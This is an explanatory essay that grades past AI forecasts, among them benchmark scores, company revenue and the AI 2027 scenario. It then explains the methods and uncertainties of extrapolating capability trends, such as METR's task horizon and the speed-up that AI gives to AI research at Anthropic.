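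People who follow AI closely did well over a single year. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* covers 421 people, half of whom expected HLMI by 2030. Around the start of 2025 they forecast scores for the end of that year:

| Benchmark | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems; 1 is an expert's score) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
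| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software faults) | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (security competitions) | 62% | 82% |

Respondents who expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2030 predicted benchmarks no more accurately than the rest. A person can therefore be good at predicting benchmarks without having a better idea of when HLMI will arrive.

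The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel, which began in 2025, has again underestimated AI progress. In *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, a survey from November and December 2025, experts forecast how AI would score on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. The median forecast was 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. By the time the institute published the answers, GPT-5.2 had scored 33%. A reader pointed out that this was only five of 15 problems, and that earlier models had solved three between them. The jump was smaller than it looked, but AI had still reached the score forecast for 2030 about five years early.

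The panel also forecast METR's task horizon, which measures the length of tasks AI can complete at a given success rate. In April and May 2026, the median expert expected the horizon at 80% success to rise from 1.5 hours to 3.4 hours by the end of the year. METR published a result of 3.1 hours on 8 May, three days before the Forecasting Research Institute closed the survey. The forecast is still open until 31 December, but AI made most of the predicted eight-month gain in under three weeks.

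In August 2025, the writer Benjamin Todd, a member of the panel, forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030, which was faster than most of the panel expected. He later reported that progress was even faster, with AI scoring 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026 (Todd 2026, *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*).

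He gives two reasons why his forecasts were too slow. First, progress had sped up in 2024 and he didn't know whether that would last, so he often forecast something halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the new trend continued. Second, he expected low scores to rise by the same number of points each period. If a score goes from 2% to 4%, that method gives 10% after three more periods, while doubling each time gives 32%. Doubling has to stop before 100%, but it was the better guide near the bottom of the scale, where most new benchmarks start.

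The MATH forecast also helps show how wide a range should be. The forecasters expected a score of about 50% after nearly four years, but models reached it in less than one year, about a quarter of the expected time. By contrast, a computer took four times as long as Simon expected to become chess champion. Recent errors therefore justify the lower end of a range that runs from a quarter of the expected time to four times that time, but that end is well supported only for test scores.

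### An unsolved problem in mathematics

The largest apparent error in the record is about mathematics. In AI Impacts' December 2024 survey, the median estimate for when AI would solve an open problem as hard as a Millennium Prize Problem was about 2054. The Millennium Prize Problems are seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars each. In September 2026 OpenAI claimed a solution to one of them, which concerns the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow.

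According to Todd, nobody had formally validated the proof by 24 October, and validation could take several years, so the forecast can't yet be judged conclusively. If the proof holds, AI took less than two years to do something the researchers expected to take about 30. Even if it fails, the survey estimate could prove far too late, because OpenAI also claimed in October to have solved hundreds of other open problems.

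Todd had given only a 7% chance of such a solution by December 2027, because he expected a bigger gap between answering hard questions with known answers and having a new idea. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, predicted in July 2025 that AI would soon produce world-class mathematicians, which Gary Marcus called "pure fantasy". Some forecasts about mathematics were still too early. jessicata records a forecast by Aidan McLau that gave OpenAI's "o-series" models a 60% chance of solving a Millennium problem during 2025, but none did.

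### Radiologists, robotaxis and computer code

Predictions about work have a worse record of coming too early, and their grades often depend on what the speaker meant.

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks helped start the current wave of AI, advised hospitals to stop training radiologists. He said it was obvious that "within five years deep learning is going to do better than radiologists", though he added that it might take ten. Both deadlines have passed, and hospitals still train and employ radiologists. Hinton later said that he had meant only image analysis and had been wrong about the timing. That narrower claim is partly defensible, because programs matched specialists in some tests on particular kinds of scan. But radiologists also carry out procedures and advise other doctors, so his advice would not have followed even if he had been right about the images.

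In April 2019 Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, said, "Next year for sure, we will have over a million robotaxis on the road." Tesla had none in 2020, and only in June 2025 did it begin a small service, with a safety monitor in each car. A weaker forecast, that the public could hire a driverless taxi somewhere by the end of 2020, would have been right, because Waymo opened such a service near Phoenix in October 2020. Waymo still relies on people for some tasks, and reportedly pays food-delivery drivers to close car doors that passengers have left open (Observer, 2026).

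People disagree about which code Dario Amodei's best-known prediction covered. In March 2025 he said, "In 3 to 6 months… AI is writing 90 percent of the code," which put the later deadline in September 2025. jessicata graded the prediction "False in the relevant sense", arguing that counting all lines of code would be meaningless because a simple script can produce millions of them. Readers suggested that he might have meant economically useful code, or code at Anthropic. One reader linked to an evaluation that found the claim false even for code at Anthropic.

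Anthropic later came closer to the prediction. In January 2026 Boris Cherny, the head of its coding product, said that AI generated "pretty much 100%" of the company's code, Observer reports. *When AI builds itself*, an essay the company published in June 2026, gave a more cautious figure of over 80% of the code it merged in May. The prediction was probably some months early for Anthropic, and nobody has yet shown that it has come true for all programmers.

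AI agents also had mixed results in 2025. *AI 2027* had predicted that personal assistants able to order food or fill in spreadsheets would struggle to find users, while coding agents would begin to change programming. Both predictions held up. Browsers with built-in agents from OpenAI and Perplexity attracted few users, and Walmart's trial of shopping inside ChatGPT disappointed, but Anthropic's coding agent was earning over $500 million a year by September. The bolder forecasts failed, including one social media user's prediction that an agent called Manus would replace half of all white-collar jobs within six months.

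People seem to have overestimated how soon AI would do jobs alone, but forecasts of how much workers would use it were too low. Most of the Forecasting Research Institute's panel expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, but the figure was 5.7%, according to Todd.

Forecasters often excuse a missed prediction as just early. The State of AI Report, an annual review that grades its own one-year predictions, attributes its misses to "Timing, more than direction". In 2023 it predicted that someone would spend over $1 billion training a single model, which was wrong after a year but came true later. The defence is fair in that case, but it would also excuse Musk's prediction about Tesla robotaxis in 2020, and being right about the direction didn't help a buyer who expected income from one that year.

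Anthropic forecast in early 2025 that AI matching Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines would emerge in late 2026 or early 2027, a deadline that is now close. In Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, a researcher outside Anthropic tried to define the claim so that it could be checked, and put the chance of it coming true at around 6%.

### Revenue and national output

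The 421 forecasters who predicted benchmark results well underestimated AI companies' revenue by almost half. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined annualised revenue (a recent period's sales scaled up to a year) of $16 billion at the end of 2025. The actual figure was $30.4 billion.

Part of the error came from the survey, which gave a starting figure of $4.7 billion that relied on OpenAI's sales in August 2024. The correct figure, for December, was about $6.4 billion. The forecasters' median implied growth of 3.4 times, which would give about $22 billion from that starting point. The rest of the error came from underestimating growth, which was about 4.8 times. A participant who reviewed her own answers on the blog Planned Obsolescence had also forecast somewhat too high on benchmarks and much too low on revenue.

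Forecasts for 2026 were also too low. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion by the end of the year, but the two companies had passed $100 billion by July. Todd may have overcorrected with his median forecast of $225 billion for the leading companies by December.

Todd wrote in 2025 that most of the wider economy would probably carry on as normal for a while. He reports that most forecasters agreed, and that large effects on GDP and employment have not appeared. AI companies' sales can beat every forecast without changing GDP or employment much, because $100 billion is about a third of one percent of American GDP.

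This success deserves little credit, because a forecaster who assumed that nothing would ever change would have been equally right, as would one who expected AGI by 2030 and its effects later. Observer argues that disruption has already begun in entry-level jobs, citing unemployment of 5.7% among recent American graduates in late 2025, compared with 4.4% overall. That gap alone doesn't show that AI is the cause.

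### *AI 2027* against events

*AI 2027* is unusually easy to check because it gives a sequence of events and puts numbers on many of them. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) compares the actual rate of change in each measure with the rate in the scenario. Overall, progress in 2025 was about 65% as fast as predicted. At that pace, an event the scenario placed one year after publication would happen after about 18 months.

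The figure depends on how the predictions are averaged. Seven of the 15 numerical predictions were about computing power, so the team averaged within each subject before combining the results. A plain average of all 15 gives 75%, and the median is 84%. OpenAI's revenue was $20 billion, ahead of the scenario's $18 billion, but its valuation reached $500 billion about four months late. The estimated speed-up of AI research was also behind, mainly because the team now thinks its starting estimate was too high.

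The grade for coding also depended on small choices. The scenario predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. The team took 74.5% as the best actual score, a gain of only a fifth of the predicted rise, and called progress surprisingly slow. An outside review, *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025), used an 82% score from the end of September, a gain of about three-quarters of the predicted rise, and called the prediction "remarkably close". The reviewers used different cut-off dates. They probably also relied on different test conditions, because they gave different scores for the same August model.

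*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) graded the scenario again in August 2026 and put the pace of actual progress at roughly 70–90% of the scenario's. The team had dropped the mid-2025 benchmark predictions and the late-2025 computing predictions from the list, so this figure does not necessarily mean that reality had caught up. Revenue had clearly moved further ahead of the scenario, which gave the largest AI company $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion.

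The political predictions for mid-2026 did worse. China had not merged its AI projects into a national effort, and *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* concludes that Anthropic and OpenAI had not reached the level of security described. The team's largest numerical error was overestimating public attention. The 421 forecasters also overestimated it for 2025. They expected 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, but only about 0.6% did. Lifland and his co-authors suspect the question was a poor measure, since AI seems far more prominent than a year earlier.

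A pace of 70–90% is a good result for such a detailed scenario, especially as its authors chose a most likely date earlier than their medians. But the result mostly tests the easy part of the scenario, because everything graded so far comes before its central claim, that AI will automate AI research and progress will then become much faster.

### Which group did best

Todd compared different groups' forecasts with AI progress over the 18 months to October 2026. He found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most, and that AI experts had also underestimated it, but by less. Leaders of AI companies were the main group to overestimate progress, though only slightly. He suggests that readers could have done well by assuming that whatever the leaders expected in six months would take six to 18 months.

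People who always expect fast progress did well in this period because progress was fast, but it could have been slower. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (2023) reports that a July 2021 review of 64 Metaculus questions about AI found weak and inconclusive evidence that forecasters had expected too much progress. The forecasting errors since 2025 are also closely related. Better models raised scores in mathematics and programming, lengthened the tasks that AI could do and brought in customers, so someone who underestimated the models would get all of those questions wrong.

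Todd also chose which forecasts to discuss and scored his own. He is frank about his errors, but his conclusion supports the view he argued in March 2025, that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility. jessicata reached nearly the opposite conclusion by reviewing predictions about 2025, most of which forecast faster progress than occurred. That collection is also biased, because people who make striking predictions about the next year tend to be those who expect a lot to happen in it. Asking everyone on a panel the same questions avoids this problem, but the choice of questions can still bias the results.

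Todd's rule for company leaders' forecasts is less reliable than his ranking. The rule works for Amodei's remark about code if he meant Anthropic's code, but there is no evidence that it works if he meant everyone's. Musk's forecast of a million robotaxis would be wrong even if he had allowed three times as long.

A good short-run record also does not identify whose forecasts about 2050 to trust. Across all 38 questions scored from the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no difference in accuracy between superforecasters and experts working in their own fields. Individuals in both groups did no better than a formula that extended the current trend. Their accuracy had no detectable relationship with their views on this century's risks.

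The longer forecasts from that tournament give reason for caution. In a follow-up survey, superforecasters gave a 3.8% chance that world output would exceed its previous record by more than 15% in some year before 2070. They gave the same event a 3% chance by 2100, as Hadshar points out. These forecasts are inconsistent, because the period to 2100 includes all the years before 2070. Skilled forecasters may not have stable opinions about an event so far away and so unlike anything they have seen.

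### Amara's saying

Roy Amara, who led the Institute for the Future, a Californian research group, is known for saying that people overestimate a technology's effect in the short run and underestimate it in the long run. People often apply this to AI, usually to mean that the excitement is premature but the technology will matter in the end.

The claim that people overestimate short-run effects fits forecasts about radiologists, robotaxis, shopping agents and public concern. It does not fit forecasts about revenue or the share of work done with AI's help, which forecasters underestimated within a year or two. They correctly expected little effect on GDP. If test scores count as effects, they are further evidence against the claim, since forecasters have underestimated most of them since 2021.

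It is too early to test the claim about the long run. Hinton's forecast is the only one here to have reached ten years, and he was too optimistic. If OpenAI's proof is sound, the researchers who estimated 2054 for a Millennium problem underestimated progress in the two years after their forecast, not in the long run.

Amara gave no dates for the short and long run, so a forecaster can fit the saying to almost any result by moving the boundary between them. Adjusting forecasts according to what they predict is better supported. Recent errors are a reason to raise forecasts of benchmark scores and AI revenue, and to set later dates for the disappearance of whole occupations. They don't clearly show whether to raise or lower forecasts of GDP.

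In the table below, the forecast horizon is the time between making a forecast and its deadline.

| Forecast | Made | Forecast horizon | Outcome | Direction of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 9 of 32 AI milestones feasible | 2016 | 5.5 years | 10, on Levermore's count | About right overall; too slow on code, too fast on some games and robotics |
| Deep learning better than radiologists, so training should stop | 2016 | 5–10 years | Hospitals still train radiologists | Too early |
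| Over a million Tesla robotaxis | 2019 | Under 2 years | None | Too early |
| 12.7% on MATH | 2021 | 10 months | 50.3% | Too low |
| 52% on MATH | 2021 | Nearly 4 years | 94.8%, six months before the deadline | Too low |
| Renewable hydrogen at $4.50 a kilogram (superforecasters) | 2022 | About 2 years | $7.50 | Too optimistic |
| 2.3% chance of Olympiad gold (superforecasters) | 2022 | About 3 years | Achieved in July 2025 | Too low |
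| 40% on FrontierMath | Around the start of 2025 | 1 year | 40.7% | About right |
| $16 billion revenue for three AI companies | Around the start of 2025 | 1 year | $30.4 billion | Too low |
| Millennium-type problem solved by about 2054 | 2024 | About 30 years | Claimed in September 2026; not validated by 24 October | Much too late, if the proof holds |
| AI writes 90% of code | March 2025 | 3–6 months | Not shown across the industry; over 80% at Anthropic by May 2026 | Too early |
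| Pace of events in *AI 2027* | April 2025 | Up to 16 months | About 65% for 2025; 70–90% on a revised list | Somewhat too fast |
| No large effect on GDP or employment | 2025 | About 18 months | None visible | Right so far |
| 33% on LiveCodeBench Pro's hard problems by the end of 2030 | Late 2025 | 5 years | 33% by the time the forecast appeared | Much too slow |
| Task horizon of 3.4 hours at 80% success | Spring 2026 | 8 months | 3.1 hours by 8 May | Open; probably too low |

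## Forecasting capability one, five and ten years ahead

Forecasters usually predict when AI will gain a capability by starting from a measured trend. They choose a measure, fit a line to data from some period, extend the line, decide which level of the measure corresponds to the capability, and widen the range of dates to allow for mistakes. Every step except extending the line, which is arithmetic, requires judgment and can move the forecast date by years.

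### Choosing a measure

Few benchmarks last long enough to show a trend. Models soon get nearly everything right, and researchers replace the test with a harder one whose scores aren't comparable. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* points out that nobody can forecast what models will score in 2035, because tests hard enough for them don't exist yet.

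METR's task horizon gets round this by rating every task by the time it takes a skilled person. The tasks run from single steps of about a second to research problems that take an expert a working day or more. Each model attempts them, and its success rate falls as the tasks get longer. METR fits an S-shaped curve to the results, of the form

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)ᵝ).

Here t is the time a human takes to do a task, and β sets how sharply the success rate falls as t rises. The success rate is 50% when t equals h, so h is the task horizon at 50% success. The task horizon at 80% success is always shorter, and is a quarter of h if β is 1. METR's best results in May 2026 were at least 16 hours at 50% success and 3.1 hours at 80%, so the choice of success rate changed the figure at least fivefold.

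People often misread the unit, which is the time a person would need to do the task. Anthropic wrote in its essay on AI building itself that its model Claude Mythos Preview "could work for" at least 16 hours. The model may take minutes to do a task that would take a person 16 hours, and it fails half the time on tasks of that length.

By 2026 METR was also running out of hard tasks. The January version of its test suite has 228 tasks, and 31 of them take at least eight hours. METR had timed people on only five of those and estimated the times for the rest. With so few long tasks, the estimated time horizon for Claude Opus 4.5 ranged from just under 3 hours to about 12, with a central figure of 5 hours 20 minutes. Claude Mythos Preview was already at the limit of what the suite could measure. The longer tasks that METR added in November raise that limit, but few people will spend weeks on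 a test, so the human times will probably remain rough.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines results from many benchmarks into a single score for each model. It assigns each benchmark a difficulty and each model an ability, choosing the values that best fit the results. Models from 2023 and 2026 can then be placed on the same scale even if they have no benchmark in common. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130, and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150. Nobody knows what a model scoring 200 could do, so the ECI is better for detecting a change in the pace of progress than for predicting when a particular event will happen.

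In the autumn of 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a third measure, which is how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen. If the model gave probability pᵢ to each word-piece that actually came next, its average surprise over N of them is

L = −(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ.

Lower perplexity is better. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger thezvi notes that OpenAI's graph shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, and then a large improvement up to GPT-6.2. Someone tracking only perplexity would have concluded in late 2025 that progress had stopped, although the task horizon had grown from minutes to hours. Perplexity covers only the first stage of training, and most of the gains in those years came from later stages. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the graph's shape is partly a measurement artefact.

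### Choosing the period to fit

METR's January data support three quite different trends, depending on where the line starts:

| Models released since | Doubling time of the task horizon | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196.5 days | 3.6 times |
| 2023 | 130.8 days | 6.9 times |
| 2024 | 88.6 days | 17 times |

A trend fitted to a long period averages over more models, while one fitted to a short period reflects the methods companies use now. But the short-period trend is more sensitive to the choice of tasks. Using data since 2023, METR found a doubling time of 165 days with its older set of tasks and 131 days with its newer set. The models were mostly the same, but METR's estimate of GPT-5's time horizon rose by 55% and its estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%.

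GPT-2 (February 2019) could manage tasks of about two seconds, and GPT-4 (March 2023) tasks of about three and a half minutes, which implies a doubling every 7.3 months. Extending that trend to February 2026 gives a task horizon of about 1.6 hours, but METR measured 12 hours. The forecast would have been too low by a factor of seven. It would have been less wrong about the date, since the trend reaches 12 hours in November 2027, 21 months late.

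In April 2026, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* formally tested whether the pace of progress had changed. It used the ECI, the logarithm of METR's task horizon, Epoch's own mathematics index, and an index built from a machine-learning test called WeirdML. The researchers fitted eight kinds of curve to the early part of each series, checked each curve's predictions against the next six months of data, then added a data point and repeated the process.

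On three of the four measures, the best predictor was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, and one for all other models. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. The fourth measure, WeirdML, showed no acceleration. It allows only five attempts and no outside tools, and companies haven't trained models for that setting, but it also had only about a year of data from before reasoning models. Epoch AI warns that the three measures that did show acceleration are concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer.

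Several other accelerating curves predicted almost as well as the two lines, so Epoch AI could not determine a growth rate. One of the eight candidates was a hyperbola, which reaches infinity on a finite date. Uncertainty about the growth rate is a serious problem for long forecasts, because two curves can agree closely for six months and then diverge, one giving steady progress and the other explosive growth. A test of six-month predictions can't show which curve is right.

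The growth rate of a total can also rise while each of its parts grows at a steady rate. Todd reports in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the revenue of leading AI companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualised rate of 8-fold in 2026. OpenAI's revenue had been growing threefold to fourfold a year and Anthropic's about tenfold. As Anthropic's share of the total rose, the total's growth rate moved towards Anthropic's. Extrapolating the acceleration would be a mistake, because the acceleration ends once Anthropic makes up most of the revenue, unless Anthropic's own growth speeds up.

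### Extending the line

As an illustration, suppose the task horizon at 50% success is 40 hours, or one working week, on 1 December 2026. Growth from 16 hours in mid-March would give about 37 hours by then if the doubling time is seven months, and about 70 hours if it is four months. The table extends both trends, counting 2,000 hours as a working year.

| Years ahead | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 4 months | Ratio |
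|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 weeks | 8 weeks | 2.4 |
| 5 | 7.6 years | 655 years | 86 |
| 10 | 2,900 years | 21 million years | about 7,400 |

The ratio between a forecast with a four-month doubling time and one with a seven-month doubling time is 2 raised to the power n(1/4 − 1/7) after n months, so it grows exponentially. With the shortest and longest doubling times METR fitted, 88.6 and 196.5 days, the ratio is about 5 after one year, 2,600 after five and 6.5 million after ten.

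A ten-year forecast of the level is therefore worthless. It isn't even clear what it would mean, since nobody has ever timed a task that takes one person 2,900 years. But most people want the date on which a model reaches some threshold, and that is much less sensitive. To get from a task horizon of h₀ to a threshold H with a doubling time D takes

D × log₂(H / h₀).

For a threshold of one working year, H / h₀ is 50, so the threshold is 5.6 doublings away. That takes 23 months on the fast trend, which gives October 2028, and 40 months on the slow one, which gives March 2030. These dates are only 17 months apart, although the two trends' levels in five years differ by a factor of 86.

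For such an event, the models would miss a deadline of December 2036 only if the average doubling time rose above 21 months, three times that of the slow trend. If the threshold were 1,000 working years, the slow trend would reach it after about nine years, and a small slowdown would be enough to miss the deadline. Someone making a ten-year forecast should therefore check how long before the deadline the slow trend reaches the threshold. Confidence in the forecast comes from that margin, and is justified only if the threshold is the right one.

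### From the benchmark to real work

METR's tasks are self-contained and easy to check, and they never require the model to deal with other people. METR scored its original tasks for messiness on a scale up to 16, and Second Thoughts reports that the average was 3.2 and none scored above 8. Writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. The trend was fairly similar for the tidier and the messier tasks, which is some reason for optimism that it extends to messier work, but none of the tasks was as messy as an ordinary research project.

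One plausible reason to expect a gap is that companies train models by letting them attempt a problem many times and rewarding the attempts that succeed. This works well when a computer can check the answer, and poorly when the answer takes months to emerge, as with a choice of research direction. Gary Marcus has argued for years that neural networks generalise poorly beyond the kind of material they were trained on. METR's November exercises support the concern. The models failed to design a useful evaluation and were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, Newsroom America reports.

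Even in programming, work that passes a benchmark's tests may not be good enough to use. METR's *Notes* summarise a March 2026 study in which project maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written fixes that passed the automatic tests of SWE-bench Verified. A model with a perfect score could therefore still have about half of its fixes rejected.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports rare measurements from real work. Between March and October 2026, agents' estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The agents did better on the longer tasks in October than they had on tasks half as long in March, so the task length they could manage at a 23% success rate more than doubled in seven months.

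Applying METR's formula to the midpoints of these ranges gives a task horizon at 50% success of about 50 minutes in March and 2 hours 15 minutes in October, a doubling roughly every five months. At 80% success, the horizon barely grows, from 13 minutes to 16. These are crude estimates, and the 80% figures are far shorter than the tasks they are based on. But they suggest how people can look at the same company and disagree. Ramez Naam's essay *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses 80% success and concludes that OpenAI's real task horizon grew dramatically more slowly from June to October than either METR's trend or *AI 2027* implied, and that the gap is widening.

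The success rate needed depends on the use. If someone can check the result in a minute and throw away the failures, 50% is good enough. An unattended agent with access to a company's payments needs far more than 80%. Success also varied with the type of work. OpenAI's agents succeeded 79% of the time when monitoring training runs, 35% when launching them, and 25% when writing code for the systems that serve models to users.

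OpenAI's figure for March is about a twentieth of the 16 hours that METR measured that spring. The comparison is loose, because the models came from different companies and OpenAI estimated the human times, but it gives an idea of how much to allow. A constant 20-fold gap adds 4.3 doublings to the wait. A growing gap does more damage. If the benchmark figure doubles every four months and the gap doubles every 12, the real figure doubles every

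1 / (1/4 − 1/12) = 6 months.

The next table shows when agents might succeed half the time at software projects that would take a skilled person a working year. It starts from 40-hour projects on 1 December 2026. The last row assumes that progress slows to half the rate of the slow trend.

| Doubling time | Benchmark tasks | Real work, with a 20-fold gap |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | October 2028 | March 2030 |
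| 7 months | March 2030 | September 2032 |
| 14 months | July 2033 | July 2038 |

The gap moves the date by one and a half to five years, about as much as the disagreement over doubling times does. It also needs its own forecast, because AI's ability to do messy work may improve at a different rate. Second Thoughts compares this with manufacturing, where the prices of wind turbines and solar panels both fell steadily, but turbine prices fell more slowly.

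### When AI speeds up AI research

The trend could steepen if AI makes AI research faster. The most detailed evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. From 12 August to 29 October, METR staff examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the effort at two and a half full-time people and adds that METR took no payment beyond free use of Anthropic's models.

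The central figure is the speed-up of 1.9 times quoted earlier (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), which METR measured on Anthropic's own version of the ECI. METR judges overall that the pace of progress on well-specified tasks is roughly double what it was from March 2024 to October 2025, but would not be surprised if the factor were 1.3 or 3. Most of that earlier period came after reasoning models began to appear, so this looks like a further acceleration beyond the one Epoch AI found.

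METR is confident that faster growth in training compute, the processing power used to train models, did not cause the speed-up. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of it, or about 0.7 of the extra 0.9. On that guess, Anthropic would have been moving at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI. People still direct the work. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that METR understood that AI could not yet, on its own, make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training, though Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life".

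METR's result of 1.9 calls for caution because it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 under other reasonable analyses and falls to 1.4 when models from all developers are included. Bot Mutiny gives METR's two explanations for the lower figure, which are that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low or that other companies may tune their models more closely to benchmarks. In *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, Chan and Huamani add METR's caveat that the speed-up may be limited to tasks that a program or a language model can grade.

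The evidence for acceleration is weaker if only released models are counted. Anthropic calculated that Claude Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above the previous trend of 13.6 points a year, putting it about five months ahead of schedule. Claude Opus 4.7, a less capable model released later, was within the margin of error of that trend. The blogger thezvi, who takes the acceleration very seriously, accepts that the public models could be read as a single jump but argues that the unreleased ones rule this out. However, outsiders can't examine the unreleased models.

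Outsiders can't examine much of the other evidence either. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and it redacted most of what METR found most informative. METR acknowledges that the public has to rely on its judgment more than is ideal. It also reports that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so full publication might not have ended the argument. Outsiders could instead count new discoveries. Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush, writing for METR, began doing this in August with public records from cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms, which anyone can use without a company's permission.

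#### What Anthropic has said

Anthropic's own estimates were lower, and they rose during the year. In May, METR (2026) judged that the company's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, because the staff survey behind it was small and coarse and the argument left out the possibility of a large speed-up before full automation. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that by August the company was publicly claiming a significant speed-up from AI, though less than twofold.

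Anthropic was less definite in a private version of its August risk report, where, Brinsa adds, its central estimate was just below 2. The company thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but still considered it plausible that the true factor exceeded 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

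The documents released with new models gave a speed-up of at least 1.5 for Opus 5.5 in September, and later 1.7 for Haiku 5.5. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure of 1.9 is higher because it includes newer models that Anthropic hasn't released. The three numbers are closer than they seemed in the public argument, and all fall inside METR's wider range.

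Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, but that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the research. He defended the redactions, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster. Both reasons are believable. The company was also about to sell shares to the public, which gave it a motive to seem ahead of its rivals and in control.

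#### Other estimates of the speed-up

Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, started from Anthropic's statement that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. He argues that, under standard economic models, this implies that an individual researcher works more than twice as fast, even though coding is only part of the job. In a simple model, if coding has a weight of one third in producing research and everything else stays the same, output rises by a factor of 8^(1/3) = 2. Others at METR disagree with his assumptions. The calculation holds only if each line of code is as useful and concise as before, which is doubtful when AI writes the code, since it can easily produce more lines than needed.

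OpenAI asked researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answer was 40% of their team's headcount. If a team with agents and 60% of its staff produces as much as a full team without agents, the agents multiply its output by 1 / 0.6, or about 1.7. The question is hypothetical, and output may not rise in proportion to headcount. Still, 1.7 is close to METR's estimate for Anthropic and far below the 12-fold gain that Anthropic's employees reported for themselves. According to Infobae, METR treated the employees' replies as very weak evidence.

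#### Whether the effect feeds on itself

A constant speed-up has limited consequences. If progress stays at twice the old pace, a milestone that was eight years away arrives in four. If the pace drops back after one year, the milestone arrives one year early.

The dramatic forecasts depend on the speed-up continuing to grow. Suppose each doubling of capability makes research m times as fast, but each new doubling takes k times as much research as the one before because the easy ideas have been used up. The time per doubling is then multiplied by k/m with each doubling. With m = 2 and k = 1.6, the doublings take 12 months, 9.6, 7.7 and so on, and infinitely many would fit into 60 months. That can't happen, so some other limit would have to apply. With k = 2.5, they take 12, 15 and 19 months, and progress slows down even though AI does more and more of the work.

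Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham also examine whether the feedback is strong enough to sustain itself, in work listed in METR's *Notes*. We can't tell from METR's figure of 1.9, which shows that AI is helping (m is above 1) but is very little evidence about k. One year of faster progress is consistent with both of the cases above.

Forecasts that include the feedback therefore differ considerably. Benjamin Todd, quoted by thezvi, extended Anthropic's internal figures and found that AI would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and could plausibly be close to doing all of it by the end of that year. Kwa's eight-parameter model, built in February, predicted 99% automation of AI research in about 2032. Recent progress has been faster than expected. According to thezvi, the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year.

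### What could slow the trend

Part of the growth since 2024 may have been a one-off. When companies began to train models to reason, that stage used little computing power, so they could increase the amount quickly. Once the stage takes up a large share of the training budget, it can grow only as fast as the budget. Ord makes the related argument that much of the recent gain came from letting models compute for longer on each problem. A company pays for that extra computing every time someone uses the model, whereas it pays for training only once. If either account is right, the doubling time should soon drift back towards seven months, but the gains already made would remain. After two years of doubling every 3.5 months instead of every seven, the task horizon is about 11 times as long as it would otherwise have been, which puts progress two years ahead of the old trend.

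Money sets a firmer limit. The computing power used for training has grown about three- to fourfold a year. If cheaper chips supply some of that growth and spending rises only 2.5-fold a year, a project that costs $10 billion today would cost almost $1 trillion after five years and $95 trillion after ten, which is most of what the world now produces in a year. Spending could conceivably grow this fast for five more years if AI companies' revenue kept multiplying, though that would be extraordinary, but it could not do so for ten. Unless AI makes the economy far larger, or researchers find ways to do much more with each chip, progress from increased computing power has to weaken well before 2036.

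Using the best models is expensive too. At list prices, OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day in October, or about $600,000 over a working year. The heaviest-using tenth of researchers each used at least $23,000 worth a day. OpenAI's internal cost must be lower than its list prices, but a capability at these prices is still some way from being cheaper than a worker.

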